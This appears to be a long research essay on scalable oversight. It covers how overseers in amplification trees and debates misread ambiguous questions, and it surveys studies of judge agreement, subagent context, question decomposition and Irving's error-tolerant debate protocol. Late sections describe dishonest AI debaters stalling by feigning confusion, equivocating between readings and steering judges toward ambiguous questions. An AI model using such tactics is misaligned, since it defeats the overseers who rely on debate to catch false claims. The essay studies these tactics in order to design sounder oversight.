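Replying to Saunders, Wei Dai pointed out that the manual and the lookup table give up one reason people had been optimistic about Christiano's approach. He quoted Daniel Dewey, who had expected the approach to cope better with unforeseen problems than more formal research on agent design would. Dewey thought such a system would learn to reason in ways that people endorse, so researchers wouldn't have to notice and formally solve every critical problem before building it. Dai argued that if all the reasoning is in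 the table, or if Bob merely unpacks what the authors put in the manual, the researchers have to foresee everything after all.

Saunders agreed "to some extent". Anyone writing a table would need a way to resolve every mistake, which could take a lot of resources. A manual's writers can also rely on Bob, who can understand a question with a typo that the computer would fail to find in the table. Saunders added that even the table differs from a formal theory because it is much longer, and its writers can make it more robust by adding entries. They could automatically include every question with harmless typos, or add 1,000 questions that check whether something has gone wrong. But they would still need processes that can correct any way the reasoning could fail. He thought this might be easier than the formal approach, though "still tricky to get right".

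Another commenter said that both the table and the manual sounded like old-fashioned AI, in which programmers write the rules by hand. The commenter therefore thought that HCH hadn't explained much about how to specify a safe system. Saunders answered that HCH might make such a system easier to specify, but he found this hard to argue rigorously without an actual specification.

For ambiguous questions, the disagreement is about how much Bob should think for himself. If every Bob follows the manual exactly, they will read "recovery" the same way wherever the definition is clear, but they will have no guidance when a patient relapses. If they use their own judgement, one Bob may see that the doctor cares about a lasting return to work, while another decides that the first return counts. Saunders's reply works best if people with the same training make similar judgements in cases the manual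 doesn't cover.

### Instructions and examples under ambiguity

No published experiment appears to have given a manual to a full tree of overseers. In the studies that come closest, people or models apply written rules to one item at a time, and nobody uses the results as subanswers to a larger question.

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) tested how well people and models use a stated rule or a set of examples to work out which task someone has in mind. They had participants label sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with X or Y. This sentence mentions an animal and an outdoor location, and either could determine its label. There were six such tasks, in three pairs. Each participant saw two labelled sentences that fitted both possible rules and then labelled a third. Some instructions named the feature that mattered, while others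 replaced it with the words "category withheld".

When the instruction didn't name the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, the same as guessing. The exception was a task about whether the sentence contained a negation, where people got every answer right without being told the rule, perhaps because a "not" stands out to them. When the instruction did name the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. OpenAI's two best models at the time came close, but the other models still did poorly.

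In a second experiment, participants had to work out the rule from up to 20 examples, with the correct answer shown after each attempt. The best model did significantly better than the people, who may have been tired or distracted. No model came close to an ideal learner, which would answer perfectly as soon as the examples ruled out all but one rule.

Tamkin and colleagues then fine-tuned an older model on 272 ambiguous sets of examples from four of the tasks. It matched the best model on the other two tasks, which it hadn't seen. Fine-tuning on similar but unambiguous sets made no difference. If Bob learns in the same way, Alice's team should have him practise on unclear questions as well as clear ones.

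The experiment was much simpler than writing a manual, because the sentences came from templates, each had only two readings, and the researchers knew both. If two readings give the same answer in half of all cases, three examples picked at random have a one in eight chance of all fitting both. An author who knows both readings can pick a single example that separates them, but one who has thought of only one reading may never include such an example.

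These models are long out of date, and later researchers have mostly studied longer rules, where readers know what the task is but disagree about particular cases.

### How often readers of the same rules agree

OpenAI's model specification, a detailed document of principles and examples for how its models should behave, may be the nearest thing to a published overseer's manual. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had each judge whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

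Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 for the three judges, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Claude flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, and the other two judges flagged about 36% each. Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the principles, not from oversights. They had designed the requests to force trade-offs between values, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests.

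In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The response listed many other topics. o3 accepted the response because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude rejected it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Both judges had read the same principle about factual accuracy, but it wasn't clear whether the principle covered omissions.

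A worked example in the specification proved just as open to interpretation. In it, a model writes a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. All of OpenAI's models had refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues considered that request directly analogous to the example, so they treated the refusals as a departure from the specification. But a reader could reasonably object that the essay, unlike a business plan, would probably have to contain false claims, and the example doesn't show whether that difference matters.

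Lawyers have long dealt with this problem, because legislators can't foresee every case either. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American legal system limits how judges can read a law. Courts follow earlier rulings and can strike down laws that are too vague. Government agencies turn general laws into detailed regulations, and records of how a law was drafted help judges work out what its authors intended. He, Nadeem and colleagues argue that developers who train models on written principles mostly lack such safeguards. Alice's team could copy some of them, for instance by adding its past decisions to the manual as examples and keeping notes on why it wrote each entry.

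Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations followed each of 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in over 85%. This measure counts a single dissenter the same as a three-to-two split, so it makes the disagreement look worse than a majority vote would.

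He and colleagues then took the five most disputed rules and gave all the judges the same method for interpreting them. They tried 12 methods adapted from law, including reading a rule narrowly, by its text, and reading it broadly, by its purpose. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the judges had no method, which gives some support for including general guidelines on interpretation in a manual. But the benefit depended on the rule. Many of the methods helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, while only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit.

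Rules that are each clear can also conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who feels tired and asks a chatbot for advice. A good response should be accurate, refer the person to experts and reduce their anxiety, and the best response depends on which of these matters most. A manual could rank them, but the right order might differ for someone with worse symptoms.

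Buyl and colleagues also examined two collections of human judgements about AI safety and found that annotators often went against a set of principles for no clear reason. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that when all the relevant principles favour one answer and annotators still disagree, some annotators have misread or ignored the text. That may be unfair, because people who label such data typically get few instructions and may never have seen the principles.

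### Training people to use written guidelines

Organisers of large labelling projects already write and test a kind of manual. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Several people label the same documents, and the organisers measure how often the labels agree and rewrite the guidelines where they differ. New annotators later practise on documents with known answers. If they do badly, the organisers retrain them or, preferably, improve the guidelines again. The paper applies the same cycle to language models, treating them like new annotators. Alice's team could prepare Bob similarly.

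*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find ambiguities and missing rules, then had five people label each item under the revised guidelines. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of items, which the paper takes as evidence that the guidelines were clear. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if there were five labels to choose from, people guessing at random would all differ only about 4% of the time. The paper also reports that the remaining disagreements were concentrated in boundary cases with no single right answer. If so, further rewriting wouldn't reveal a correct label for those cases, though whoever writes the guidelines could still choose one.

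It may also matter who reads the guidelines. In *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looked for serious failures in step-by-step instructions written by models. They agreed poorly at first, scoring 0.273 on a scale similar to kappa. The researchers then gave candidates a short test and chose the three who best understood the task. In the final round of 200 examples, agreement ranged from 85% to 88%. The two results use different measures, so we can't tell how much agreement improved, or how much of any improvement came from choosing different people. Saunders allows for this in his third picture, where the team writes the manual, trains Bob and monitors his work.

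### Whether rewriting the rules helps

He and colleagues also tried removing ambiguity from the rules themselves. They had a model rewrite five disputed rules and kept the versions that produced the least disagreement when a single judge model read them in 12 different ways. On 5,000 new conversations, disagreement fell sharply for all five. For a rule about torture, slavery and cruelty, it dropped from 0.265 to 0.027, where 0 means every reading gives the same verdict.

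The original rule required every response to "discourage and oppose" these things, while the new one forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. (He and colleagues describe this change the other way round in their discussion, apparently by mistake.) Seven people compared the two rules, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response about baking bread follows the new rule and breaks a literal reading of the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture, so the new rule's weaker requirement probably accounts for much of the improvement. He and colleagues acknowledge that applying a rule more consistently doesn't guarantee that the results match what its author intended.

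In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared model judges with human raters. They asked GPT-4o and a Llama model to score student essays and to judge how well other models had followed instructions. They added context and three scored examples to some of the scoring guides. They measured agreement by how similarly the model and human raters ranked the items, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship.

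The results depended on the model and the task. For word choice in one set of essays, the additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.452 to 0.554 but lowered Llama's from 0.547 to 0.507. For following instructions, they barely changed GPT-4o's agreement, which went from 0.464 to 0.471. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the tasks differed because the example essays answered the same prompt as the essay being scored, while the examples of following instructions came from other requests, with different questions to check. A manual's examples may therefore help most with questions very similar to them, but an overseer in a tree will often face new ones.

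Huynh and colleagues also tested whether splitting a judgement into parts helps, which is relevant to amplification. When GPT-4o gave one overall score for following instructions, its agreement with people was 0.536. When it answered a list of yes-or-no questions, agreement was 0.464 if it saw them separately and 0.167 if it saw them all at once, in which case it answered "yes" too often. Asking the questions separately might still have lost information because each counted equally toward the total, even if some mattered more.

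More detailed instructions don't reliably help either. *CQA-Eval* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of long answers to medical questions with those of clinical experts. Fine-grained instructions could improve agreement about whether an answer was correct when raters used a three-point scale, but coarser instructions worked better for judging relevance.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, come closest to testing how Alice's team might revise a manual. They gave five judge models from three companies the scoring guides for news summaries, medical conversations and chat, and found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote 23 of these clauses, using the disputed cases and the judges' explanations, and added examples where suitable ones existed. For comparison, it also rewrote 23 clauses that weren't among the most disputed.

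On the summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rewriting the other clauses left it almost unchanged, at 0.572. Neither rewrite detectably improved the judges' agreement with human experts. On all three sets of material, that agreement was slightly lower with the disputed clauses rewritten than with the others, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. On the medical conversations and the chat, the rewriting didn't clearly improve agreement among the judges, though only a small part of the medical material involved the rewritten clauses. Three of the five judges were Claude models, including the one that did the rewriting, so the rewriting may have favoured wording that those three interpret the same way.

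One error involved a seemingly clear rule that a response should fail if it asked the user for more information. In a preliminary check, a judge correctly explained that a response had asked follow-up questions and should fail, but then mixed up the verdicts and recorded the criterion as met. A worked example showing a failed response next to the right verdict might have prevented this.

Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using some human judgements or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. The same approach would work for the entry on recovery. If some Bobs count from the first return to work and others from the lasting one, Alice's team learns that the entry is unclear, but it needs to ask the doctor which date she wants. In a tree made of copies of one model, the team might not even get that warning, because all the copies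 could choose the same wrong date.

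## Passing on context and asking what was meant

Every overseer gets the same manual, so a copy can't learn from it that today's patient delivers post on foot. The doctor has to include that fact in her question, or the copy has to ask her what she meant. Both remedies apply to individual messages, so nobody has to foresee the misunderstanding when writing the manual.

### Making a question stand alone

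Suppose the doctor is comparing two operations for torn knee cartilage. In the older one the surgeon cuts the torn part away, and in the newer one the surgeon stitches it. She has been reading about both when she sends a copy the question "How often does it fail?" She means the stitching. The copy sees only those five words, and she can improve them in stages:

1. "How often does the new operation fail?" This gets rid of "it", but a copy that doesn't know which operations she is comparing can't tell which one is new.
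2. "How often does stitching torn knee cartilage fail?" Now the copy knows which operation to look up. It still doesn't know what counts as failure, which could be a torn stitch on a scan or a knee that goes on hurting.
3. "Of patients who have torn knee cartilage stitched, what share need another operation on the same knee within five years?"

The last version has 20 words, four times as many as the original. A person or a language model could have made the first two changes from the doctor's notes. Only the doctor could have made the third, because her notes don't include what she counts as a failure. A model rewriting the question would have had to guess, and the copy couldn't have distinguished that guess from her own decision.

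### What to send with the question

The doctor could instead keep her wording and attach material that explains it. Her choice of material affects how much the copy has to read, how much of her reasoning the copy sees, and how far its answer can still serve as an independent check on that reasoning.

| What the copy receives | Length | What it reveals | Independence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
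| The full history | Grows with every step of the work | Everything, including the doctor's guesses and the patient's details | Weakest, because the copy sees what the doctor expects to find |
| A summary | Short | Whatever the summary's writer kept | The copy inherits the writer's omissions and mistakes |
| The parent question and its purpose | A sentence or two | What the answer is for | The copy can guess which answer would suit the doctor |
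| References it can open | Short at first, then as long as whatever it opens | Whatever it has permission to read | Copies that open different documents make different mistakes |

References are cheap, but a copy that sees nothing odd about the question has no reason to open them.

Companies that build AI agents have faced the same choice. Their products often hand parts of a job to "subagents", further copies of a model that each receive a written task. Cognition's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argues for sending subagents the full history. In its example, which *Cognition / Devin* retells, an agent splits up the job of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, and one subagent makes a background that looks like Super Mario. Cognition considers it insufficient to copy the original request to every subagent, because by the time the main agent delegates anything, it has usually had a long conversation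 with the user and looked things up, and any of those details may affect what the subtask means.

A speaker quoted in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition Does Not Use Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that the danger grows as subtasks become more nuanced, because it gets easier to "forget to pass some details through". The doctor's question about failure rates went wrong in this way.

Full histories are long, however. *The Orchestrator's Tax* describes a programmer who asked a main agent to check on its subagents and expected a short report. The agent instead pulled in one subagent's entire transcript, which was tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, by contrast, a subagent reads a customer's whole order history and passes back only the 50 to 100 tokens that the main agent needs. Anthropic recommends this when a subtask produces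 more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant, and when it is clear what information to extract. For the doctor's question, that isn't clear until she has decided what a failure is.

Stating the purpose and limits of a task takes much less space. ZenML's *Building Production Multi-Agent Research Systems with Claude* summarises what Anthropic learned from its own research product. Each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Without these, subagents repeat each other's work or leave gaps. Early versions allowed instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", which left the subagent to choose the years, countries and purpose of the research.

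Developers sometimes withhold context on purpose. Lecture slides from UT Austin advise giving a reviewing agent a bounded question and selected evidence, without the history of the work, so that the reviewer has no need to defend the reasoning of the agent that did the work. In the medical case, a copy that has read the doctor's note "surgery looks better so far" may give her the figure she expects, so its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right.

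The advice has also changed as developers gained experience. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) revisited the case against multi-agent systems that he had made for Cognition ten months earlier. According to eChai Ventures' guide for company founders, *Should I build one agent or a team of agents working together?*, the revised rule allows extra agents to research or review, as long as only one agent writes. This stops agents from making conflicting changes, but a research agent can still answer the wrong question.

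All of this is practical advice argued from examples, and its only figure is second-hand. Deep Agent SDK's *Subagents Are Context Compression Functions, Not Team Members* cites research on more than 200 records of agents working together, in which 36.9% of failures came from misalignment between the agents. Misalignment covers more than misread instructions, so this figure is at most a rough upper limit on the share of failures that began with a misread instruction.

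### Answering each subquestion in a fresh context

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues measured what happens when the copies receive only the subquestion. They wanted a model's written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reaches its answer, and weren't studying ambiguity. Ought gives a similar reason for splitting tasks: people can supervise a model's reasoning more easily once it is explicit.

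The researchers used an Anthropic model built on the same base as Claude 1.3 and gave it 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections. They compared three ways of reasoning:

- In chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers.
- In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one after another, with the original question in view throughout.
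- In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions, and a fresh copy that sees nothing else answers each one. The model then answers the original question from the results.

For factored decomposition, the researchers told the model that whoever answered a subquestion wouldn't see the original problem. They instructed it never to write "the teacher" without explaining who the teacher was, and to quote any passage the answerer would need. A subquestion could also contain a placeholder for an earlier answer. For example, to find the maiden name of a basketball player's wife, the model first generates a subquestion about who holds the scoring record. The next subquestion is about that player's wife, and the model replaces the placeholder with "LeBron James" before a new copy sees it. This substitution resolves pronouns like "it" and "he" almost mechanically, as long as the earlier answer is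 right.

| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed when the researchers put a mistake into the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The second row measures whether the model relies on its stated reasoning. If it gives the same answer after someone has corrupted the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce the answer. Factored decomposition did best on this test and on the one with a misleading user. The copies answering the subquestions usually hadn't seen the user's suggestion, so it couldn't sway them.

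Comparing the two kinds of decomposition gives the best estimate of how much isolation lowers accuracy, since both use subquestions and differ mainly in what the answerer can see. Accuracy was 3.8 points lower with isolation, a difference of about 46 of the 1,200 questions. Misread subquestions may account for only part of this, because a copy that sees the original question and its answer options can also work out which facts would help to choose between them.

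Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed subquestions that nobody could answer without more context, even though they had added examples to their instructions to prevent this. They don't report how many there were. The answering copy could reply "Unknown", as it does to "What is the dog's name?" in a worked example, and the model could then rewrite its subquestion. Sometimes the model repeated the same wording instead and again got no answer.

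Another of their tests shows how easily lost context can be mistaken for independence. The researchers gave the model questions from users who had first described their own opinions. A model that ignored those opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. This model disagreed in 4.7% of its answers with chain of thought and in 14.7% with factored decomposition. The researchers don't count the higher rate, which could look like less flattery, as evidence of more faithful reasoning. They think the model had probably failed to phrase its subquestions in a way that let it infer the user's views.

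The experiment used one model, which newer models have long since surpassed, so the harm from isolation may be quite different today. Separate contexts have since become a standard tool in agent products, where Anthropic recommends them to keep the main conversation short and to search in parallel.

### Summaries in place of the full text

OpenAI had tried a middle course, passing on summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, a task directly inspired by amplification. A simple program cut each book into passages. The model summarised every passage, then groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. People rated the summaries at each step. The researchers estimated that training on whole books without splitting them would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

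A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the model also received summaries of earlier parts, which helped. Versions that included the earlier text itself did worse, even though it contains more information. The researchers explain that the model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, which didn't leave enough room to use the earlier text.

The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, too recently for it to have seen them. Readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, a score human summaries sometimes received, but on average its summaries were much worse than human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because they contained the errors from every level below.

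At least one of those errors was a misreading. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The people who rated each step would have had trouble catching this, because they were told to compare a summary only with the text the model had received, and that text could reasonably be read as describing a marriage proposal.

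Earlier summaries can't always prevent such errors, because the summarizer may not yet know which details later readers will need. A clue in a detective story may seem too trivial to include until the last chapter explains it. Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds up through many small details, none important enough for a chapter summary.

The limit of 2,048 tokens is now much less of an obstacle. The programmer's main agent accidentally read a transcript at least ten times that long, and a model that could read the whole chapter would probably recognise the dance. But amplification is meant for more material than any single overseer can read, so someone still has to decide what to leave out.

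### Splitting text into claims

Researchers who check the accuracy of model-written text have studied self-contained wording more closely than anyone working on amplification. Their programs split an answer into short claims and look for evidence for each one separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a statement that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If a program shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a checker may reject it after finding a figure that includes those departments. If the program keeps every detail in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua keeps the central fact and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate labels, so the checker can mark one label wrong without rejecting the rest.

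It isn't obvious how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim seems complete, but Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a particular podcast. A checker who doesn't know this might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency seems incomplete, but it can only mean one court.

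Metropolitansky and Larson therefore ask whether the missing context would change the verdict. A model writes the fullest version of each claim that it can. A checking program then searches for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and the researchers compare the results. They ran this test on claims taken from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot, including those extracted by Claimify, their own program. With Google as the search engine, Claimify's claims came out as follows:

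- In 16.3% of cases, there was no context to add.
- In 11.5%, the short and full versions received different verdicts.
- In 7.9%, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. This could happen if a checker confirmed that "Miller has been described as an architect" by finding a man who designs buildings, when the text was about the architect of an immigration policy.
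- In 5.8%, the short version did better, because the search for the full version failed to find evidence that supported it.

In most of the remaining cases the missing context made no difference. Overall, 80.6% of Claimify's claims gave a satisfactory result, compared with 78.2% to 78.4% for three rival programs. Some verdicts may have changed only because two searches returned different pages. Even so, the results suggest that a short question often works, and that the hard part is knowing which questions need more context.

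Claimify also looks for words with an unclear reference and for sentences whose grammar allows two readings, then checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one of them. If they would, it rewrites the sentence; otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly lets a model stop and answer "Cannot be decontextualized". Metropolitansky and Larson didn't measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity.

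Claimify puts brackets around context it adds that the sentence only implied, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The same notation would help the doctor. If a model had expanded her question to "How often does stitching torn cartilage fail [need a second operation]?", the brackets would show the copy which words were hers.

Added context can be wrong. Liu and colleagues compared the claims that three programs extracted from 200 long answers. VeriScore, an earlier program, had the highest share of claims that two judge models considered self-contained, about 97% or 98% depending on the judge. But the judges also found that the original text didn't support 3% to 4% of VeriScore's claims, compared with under 2% of TriQua's. When the researchers read some of these unsupported claims, they saw that VeriScore had sometimes added context that the text didn't contain.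 About 5% of TriQua's claims weren't self-contained. At that rate, about six subquestions in a tree of 120 would lack context that a reader needed to fully understand them.

Liu and colleagues also checked short claims without splitting them, with the evidence already supplied. This gave the best overall results. On a 100-point scale that penalises both false alarms and misses, it scored 86.2 with the larger of two models, against TriQua's 85.9, and 87.6 with the smaller one, against 83.5. The test favoured whole claims because the checker didn't have to search for anything, but the results still suggest that an overseer should split only the questions that are too big to handle whole.

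### Asking back

A fact-checking program can discard a sentence it can't interpret, but a copy working for the doctor is supposed to return an answer. When it is unsure what she meant, it can ask her, answer and state how it read the question, or answer separately for each plausible reading.

People do all of these on Reddit. *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) collects exchanges from a forum for questions that people might be embarrassed to ask elsewhere. One user asked whether the tone of a siren depends on the speed of the emergency vehicle. Another asked if they meant the pitch rising as the vehicle approaches, and explained the physics in case they did. The first user replied that they wanted to know how the crew triggers different sounds. It took one extra message to discover the misreading, and that message would have answered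 the question if the guess had been right.

The researchers studied 500 such exchanges, each consisting of a question, an answer and the asker's reply. They chose 400 of them because the answer seemed to miss the point, so the sample doesn't measure how often that happens. Two language models listed possible readings of each question. Another model then identified which readings were covered by each Reddit user's answer and by the answers of 12 language models, which were limited to five sentences.

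On average, one person's answer covered 44% of the listed readings, and one model's answer covered 77%. Srikanth and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on particular readings and negotiate with the asker, while models try to cover everything. The real gap may be smaller, because language models wrote the list and it may favour readings that occur to them, and because human annotators considered only 76% of a sample of the readings reasonable.

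An answer can also cover many readings without focusing on the most likely one. When someone asked "Why can't I get drunk?", most people took it as a question about how the asker was drinking, but the models discussed the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol. Spreading five sentences over several readings leaves little room for the one the asker cares about.

The models had only one turn, so the study can't show how often they would have asked for clarification when they needed it. It does show that asking doesn't always settle what was meant. When pressed to explain, someone who had asked whether literature could "not be about humans" said they were probably asking whether biology textbooks count as literature, but they weren't sure.

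The best way to handle an unclear question in a tree of overseers depends on where the question is. In the earlier tree, each question splits into three over four levels, so each top-level subquestion has 39 more below it. Asking the doctor what a top-level subquestion means takes a copy one exchange and may save all 39 from being wasted. At the bottom, where a subquestion has none below it, looking up both figures may be quicker than asking her which one she wants.

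Answering under several readings at every level would take far too much work. If each subquestion had two readings and the overseers answered both, the 120 subquestions would become 1,554 (6 + 36 + 216 + 1,296). The overseers would also have to keep track of which answers belonged to which reading.

Asking has other drawbacks. If the doctor can send only a fixed number of subquestions, a reply of "Which operation?" uses one up. If the unclear phrase came from the patient, the doctor may have to ask the patient what she meant. And for a low-bandwidth overseer, each request for clarification must belong to the small set of permitted inputs.

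A copy can ask only about an ambiguity it has noticed, but it can routinely state how it interpreted the question, whether or not it noticed one. If every answer about failure rates begins "Counting second operations within five years", the doctor will see any mismatch with what she meant, even when the copy never considered another meaning. This adds a few words to every answer that she usually won't need, and it works only if she reads them.

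### When one side wants delay

Asking for clarification works among copies because they all want the doctor to get a good answer. A copy gains nothing from a pointless question, and she has good reason to reply clearly. She can also take the question at face value, since a copy that asks which operation she meant probably found her wording unclear.

In a debate, a request for clarification may be a stalling tactic. A dishonest debater loses if the argument reaches a step that the judge can check, so using up rounds helps them. Suppose a debate has six rounds and needs five to narrow down to one row of a trial's results. Two needless requests for clarification would leave too few rounds to get there. If the debate is then ruled a draw, the dishonest debater avoids a loss. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers saw debaters stall by feigning confusion.

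Banning such questions would hurt honest debaters, who do encounter vague claims. The rules could instead count each question against the asker's own allowance of text. They could also require a debater who is unsure of a phrase to propose a reading and continue on that basis unless the opponent objects, as the Reddit user did with the siren, so that the debate doesn't have to wait for a reply. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a dishonest debater could still propose absurd readings and make the opponent use up words correcting them.

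Answering under several readings is even riskier in a debate. It helps the doctor to learn that a treatment takes six weeks if she means healing and 14 if she means work. But a debater who says that "displacement" could mean the ice or the ice with its air, and then carries on arguing, can still equivocate by switching between the two meanings. The judge should accept two readings only if the debater's whole argument works under each separately.

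Passing on context can also help a dishonest debater. Cross-examination works because the saved copy of a debater has no information about which claim its opponent will attack. If the organisers gave that copy the full history of the debate, as Cognition advises for subagents, it could choose the meaning that suited its side.

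## Protocols that tolerate some misread questions

Definitions, added context and cross-examination can prevent misreadings, but not all of them. A judge who misreads one question in 100 may still reach the right verdict if the verdict doesn't depend on that question. Researchers have therefore looked for debate protocols that remain safe when some answers are wrong.

All of this work deals with human error in general, including bias and faulty reasoning, rather than ambiguity, so applying it to misreadings is an inference. If Alice asks about going back to work and the doctor thinks she is asking about healing on a scan, we can count the doctor's reply as a wrong answer to Alice's question. This works as long as the question has one intended reading. If the same words mean different things in different debates, no single answer is right in all of them.

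### A judge with errors in unknown places

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, Geoffrey Irving represents human judgement as a human oracle, H. People don't always answer in the same way, so H maps each question to a probability distribution over answers. This is written H: X → ΔY, where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers and ΔY is the set of distributions over Y. If 70% of judges would take "recovered" to mean healed and answer "yes", and the rest would take it to mean back at work and answer "no", H gives "yes" a probability of 0.7.

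Debate is a shortcut for a much larger procedure that would work through the whole tree of arguments and ask H every leaf question. Asking a question several times evens out random errors but not systematic ones, such as a misreading that most judges share. To avoid systematic errors, the procedure would have to reach its conclusion through different questions, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement.

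He looks for a protocol that is safe as long as H doesn't make too many errors, even if nobody knows which answers are wrong. He assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. If ε is 0.01, H has at most a 1% chance of wrongly answering a question drawn from μ.

### Letting the critic overwrite answers

Irving's protocol gives extra power to Bob, who is trying to show that Alice's claim is false:

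1. Bob chooses a rule that accepts or rejects every possible question.
2. The rule may reject at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob can replace her answer with any answer he likes.

Letting Bob overwrite some of the judge's answers helps if he is honest. If the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions and Bob may overwrite 1%, he can correct all her wrong answers. A false claim that relied on her mistakes then fails. But a dishonest Bob can overwrite right answers with wrong ones, so a true claim needs an argument that survives this too. Irving says that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if there is an argument for her claim that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors.

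Suppose Alice's case for surgery depends on one trial in which patients "recovered" in six weeks. Bob can reject the question of whether they recovered, answer "no", and win. If she has five trials that measured recovery in different ways, and any three are enough to support her case, Bob has to overwrite the answers about three of them to win. Whether he can depends on how large a share of μ those questions make up.

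Nobody could write Bob's rule down, because it has to cover every possible question. Borrowing an idea from cross-examination, Irving replaces the rule with a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff. The organisers save Cliff at the start, after Bob has seen the main question. They draw sample questions from μ and ask Cliff which ones he would reject. In a sample of 1,000, he should reject about 10 if he keeps to a 1% limit, and about 50 if he rejects 5%.

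Alice and Bob then debate. When they reach a question for the judge, the organisers ask Cliff about it, and if he rejects it, Bob sets the answer. The organisers reset Cliff after each question, so he can't keep his rejections for the one that turns out to matter. Alice and Bob know what he will do because both develop from the same saved state.

Irving's main concern is that Cliff must work out a great deal in advance. Cliff would have to recognise that "recovered" is ambiguous without having seen the argument it belongs to. Irving suggests building up Cliff's rule gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how, because different branches can ask overlapping questions. He is also unsure how much of the result still holds when the debaters have limited computing power. Bob could then reject only sets of questions he can describe efficiently.

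### Ordinary questions and the ones debaters ask

The limit on errors depends on which questions μ covers. These could be the questions people normally receive, or the leaf questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. The UK AISI post warns that the two sets can be very different.

Suppose 1% of ordinary questions are ambiguous, and the judge misreads all of those and no others. She makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 ordinary questions, which meets a 1% limit on errors. Now suppose debaters learn in training that ambiguous questions help them win, and they make half their leaf questions ambiguous. In 10,000 debates that each end with one leaf question, she makes 5,000 mistakes. She reads as well as before and still meets the 1% limit on ordinary questions, but that limit alone doesn't keep her error rate low in debates.

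Adding the rejection rule leads to one of two problems. If Bob's 1% allowance applies to leaf questions, he can correct only 100 of the 5,000 mistakes. If it applies to ordinary questions, he can reject every ambiguous question and correct all 5,000. But a dishonest Bob could then set the final answer in half of all debates, and an honest Alice would lose whenever her case depended on an ambiguous question.

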